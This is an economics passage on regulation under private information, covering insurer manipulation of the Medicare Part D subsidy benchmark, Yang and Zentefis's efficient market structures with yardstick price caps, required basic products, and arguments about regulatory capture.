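Since 2006, private insurers have sold Medicare's prescription-drug cover, known as Part D. Poorer members can get a subsidy that pays the whole premium of any basic plan priced at or below a regional benchmark. If a subsidised member does not choose a plan, the government assigns her at random to one that qualifies. This assignment is a tie-breaking rule, because the qualifying plans all charge her no premium and the government decides which insurer gets her.

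The rule creates a jump in profits like the one in the market with one buyer. A plan priced at the benchmark gets its full share of assigned members but would lose them all by charging a cent more. Insurers therefore have a reason to price up to the benchmark, since a lower premium brings no additional assigned members.

The benchmark also depends on the insurers' prices, because it is an average of premiums in the region, weighted by enrolment. Suppose one insurer has two plans there, and the first carries 40 per cent of the weight. If the insurer raises the first plan's premium by \$10, the benchmark rises by \$4. The second plan can then charge \$4 more and still receive assigned members. An insurer with a single plan could not do this, because it would lose its assigned members if its premium rose above the benchmark.

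Decarolis (2015), in *Medicare Part D: Are Insurers Gaming the Low Income Subsidy Design?*, found several instances of this behaviour among the largest insurers in the programme's first five years. Using an index of how easily insurers could manipulate the subsidy in each region, he estimated that manipulation explained a large share of the growth in premiums between 2006 and 2011. He concluded that removing the distortion could make the programme cheaper without making its members worse off.

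The random draw was fair among qualifying plans, but insurers could influence which plans qualified, and that caused the trouble. The efficient rule in the theory also depends on the firms' menus, so a regulator applying it would have to watch for the same kind of manipulation.

The assigned members are not indifferent between plans either, because plans cover different drugs. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) used the random assignment as an experiment. Members mostly stayed in their assigned plans, even when those plans covered their existing drugs badly and they ended up taking much less medicine. Economic models assume that a customer who doesn't switch has nothing to gain from switching, which was wrong here. A regulator could do better than a random draw by matching members to plans that cover the drugs they already take. It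 has the records to do so, and no insurer would have to reveal its costs.

### When firms have private information too

The regulator, which cannot see customers' types, may not know firms' costs either. In 1982 David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out how to regulate a monopolist whose costs the regulator does not know. *Market Structure Design* (Yang and Zentefis, 2022) extends the problem to several firms with different products.

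Yang and Zentefis model a market in which each firm privately knows its own cost and each customer wants one unit from one firm. They compare every way of organising this market, including price competition, quantity competition and auctions. They call a market structure efficient if no other structure can raise expected consumer surplus, or any firm's expected profit at any cost level, without lowering another of these. They prove that every efficient structure is equivalent to price competition with two additions. Each firm receives or pays a lump sum that depends on its own price, and each faces a "yardstick price cap" that depends on its rivals' prices. A firm that posts a price above its cap is not allowed to sell.

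The lump sums lead each firm to post a price that reflects its true cost. As Yang and Zentefis (2023) explain in *Regulating Oligopolistic Competition*, a later version of the paper, the regulator can then infer the firms' costs from their prices and decide which firms are worth having in the market. The regulator uses the caps to carry out that decision.

In one of their examples, customers' values for two products are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A firm with unit cost $c$ also has a fixed cost of $c$, and the regulator gives profits and consumer surplus equal weight. Each firm then posts a price equal to its unit cost. A second firm is worth having only if the additional choice benefits customers by more than the fixed cost. If its rival's price is 0, the cap works out at 0.115. If the rival charges 0.1, the cap is 0.142, because a second product adds more when the first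 is expensive. If the rival's price is so high that the regulator keeps it out, the cap is 0.268. (The paper's printed formula gives slightly looser caps because it overstates the surplus when the two prices differ.)

A regulator that cared only about customers would want higher posted prices, because a low-cost firm can always pretend to have high costs. The more the regulator lets high-cost firms sell, the more it must pay low-cost firms to be honest. Posted prices above cost reduce those payments by limiting sales. If costs are spread evenly upwards from zero, each firm would post twice its cost.

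Yang and Zentefis also prove that a market without lump-sum transfers can be efficient only if firms have no private information about their costs, and they conclude that "regulation is generically necessary." If a firm's sales are its only income, its price has to cover its costs and leave enough profit that it won't imitate a firm with higher costs. Customers then respond to that profit margin as well as to the cost, so some buy the wrong product or nothing.

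The theorem compares the market with a regulator who can tax customers even if they buy nothing, knows how values and costs are distributed, and costs nothing to run. It shows that an unregulated market falls short of this ideal but not by how much, and a small loss would not justify an expensive regulator. The model also assumes private values, so it doesn't apply to insurers that learn about their costs from who buys. The regulator's scheme still gives firms a reason to post honest prices, which makes it better than a tie-breaking rule that relies on their own cost reports.

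For regulators who cannot calculate the transfers, Yang and Zentefis suggest admitting only the firms with the lowest prices. They say this works well for cheap, outdated products such as flip phones, because the loss is never more than the average value customers place on their favourite product. But with no fixed costs, the total surplus cannot exceed that average value either. The rule could therefore lose all the surplus and still satisfy the bound, which is small for cheap products only because their total surplus is small.

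### What partial regulation can achieve

Two papers from 2026 examine a regulator that has more limited aims and faces a single firm. *Inequality-Aware Regulation* (Mäkimattila, 2026) studies a monopolist that sells a range of qualities. If the regulator cares most about the customers who would pay least, the best policy is to require one or more affordable basic products and leave the firm free to design and price the rest.

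This can work well in the quality market with types spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the regulator requires the monopolist to offer quality 0.5 at cost, 0.125. The monopolist then does best by adding cheaper, lower-quality products for customers with low types and keeping its premium products for customers with types above 0.75. It must cut the premium prices by 0.19 because those customers could now buy the basic product.

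| | Customers who buy | Total surplus | Firm | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 50% | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| One required basic product | 87.5% | 0.160 | 0.013 | 0.147 |
| Efficient quality for everyone | 100% | 0.167 | | |

One rule recovers most of the surplus that the monopolist was wasting. The regulator needs to know the firm's costs, but it doesn't need to know any customer's type or approve the rest of the menu. If costs were more than about 11 per cent above the regulator's estimate, the firm would lose money and close, and customers would get nothing. Mäkimattila therefore lets the firm choose between basic requirements. New York's Affordable Broadband Act, for example, lets internet providers offer either a slower basic service at a low maximum price or a faster one at a higher maximum.

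In *Screening Frontiers* (2026), Frank Yang considers a monopolist that knows each customer's value and can charge each one a personal price. The monopolist's costs may depend on the customer, as they do in lending and insurance. If adverse selection is mild, the regulator does best to require one price for everyone and can ignore the firm's data. If it is severe, the regulator should allow personal prices and use taxes to pass the gains on to customers. A regulator that cannot tax would lose the second option, and uniform pricing would be the safer protection.

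These results are for a single firm. Requiring a basic product has different effects when the firm has a competitor. In an insurance market with common values, for example, a rival not subject to the requirement could take the customers whose premiums were paying for the basic product.

### The case against intervention

The weakest point of most of these schemes is the information they need. A government must know how risk is distributed to set a tax on policies, and how each type would rank new contracts to approve them. Yang and Zentefis's regulator must know the distribution of customers' values, which firms spend large sums trying to learn. Firms that supply such information to their regulator can adjust their reports, as happened with the coding of diagnoses. In Part D, insurers could influence the subsidy without misreporting anything, because the prices they were free to set determined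 it.

A rule can also outlast the conditions that justified it. In the insurance example, compulsory full cover helps everyone when 10 per cent of customers are high-risk, but if that share rises to 30 per cent, it costs each low-risk customer 2.3. A regulator that cannot observe types may not notice the change, and even if it did, high-risk customers would oppose ending the mandate.

Regulated firms have stronger reasons to lobby than their customers do. The government first proposed roughly flat Medicare Advantage payment rates for 2027, along with changes to risk adjustment. According to CSG Actuarial's *CMS Gives Medicare Advantage Rates a 2.48% Bump for 2027 Plan Year* (2026), insurers warned that this would force them to cut benefits and leave some markets. The government ultimately raised rates by 2.48 per cent, and insurers' share prices rose. The increase came mainly from delaying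 the changes to risk adjustment.

This may have been capture, meaning the regulator served the industry instead of the public, or a reasonable response to rising medical costs, which insurers know more about than the government does. An outsider cannot easily tell which, because insurers hold most of the information that would settle the question.

Attar and colleagues argue that regulators should control how firms price and leave customers free to choose their cover. The regulator doesn't need to identify anyone's type for either their ban on cross-subsidies or public basic cover. But firms can get around the ban by moving costs between policies in their accounts, and a state that prices basic cover below its average cost will run a deficit. Simple rules reduce the opportunities for gaming, but competent and independent people still need to enforce them.
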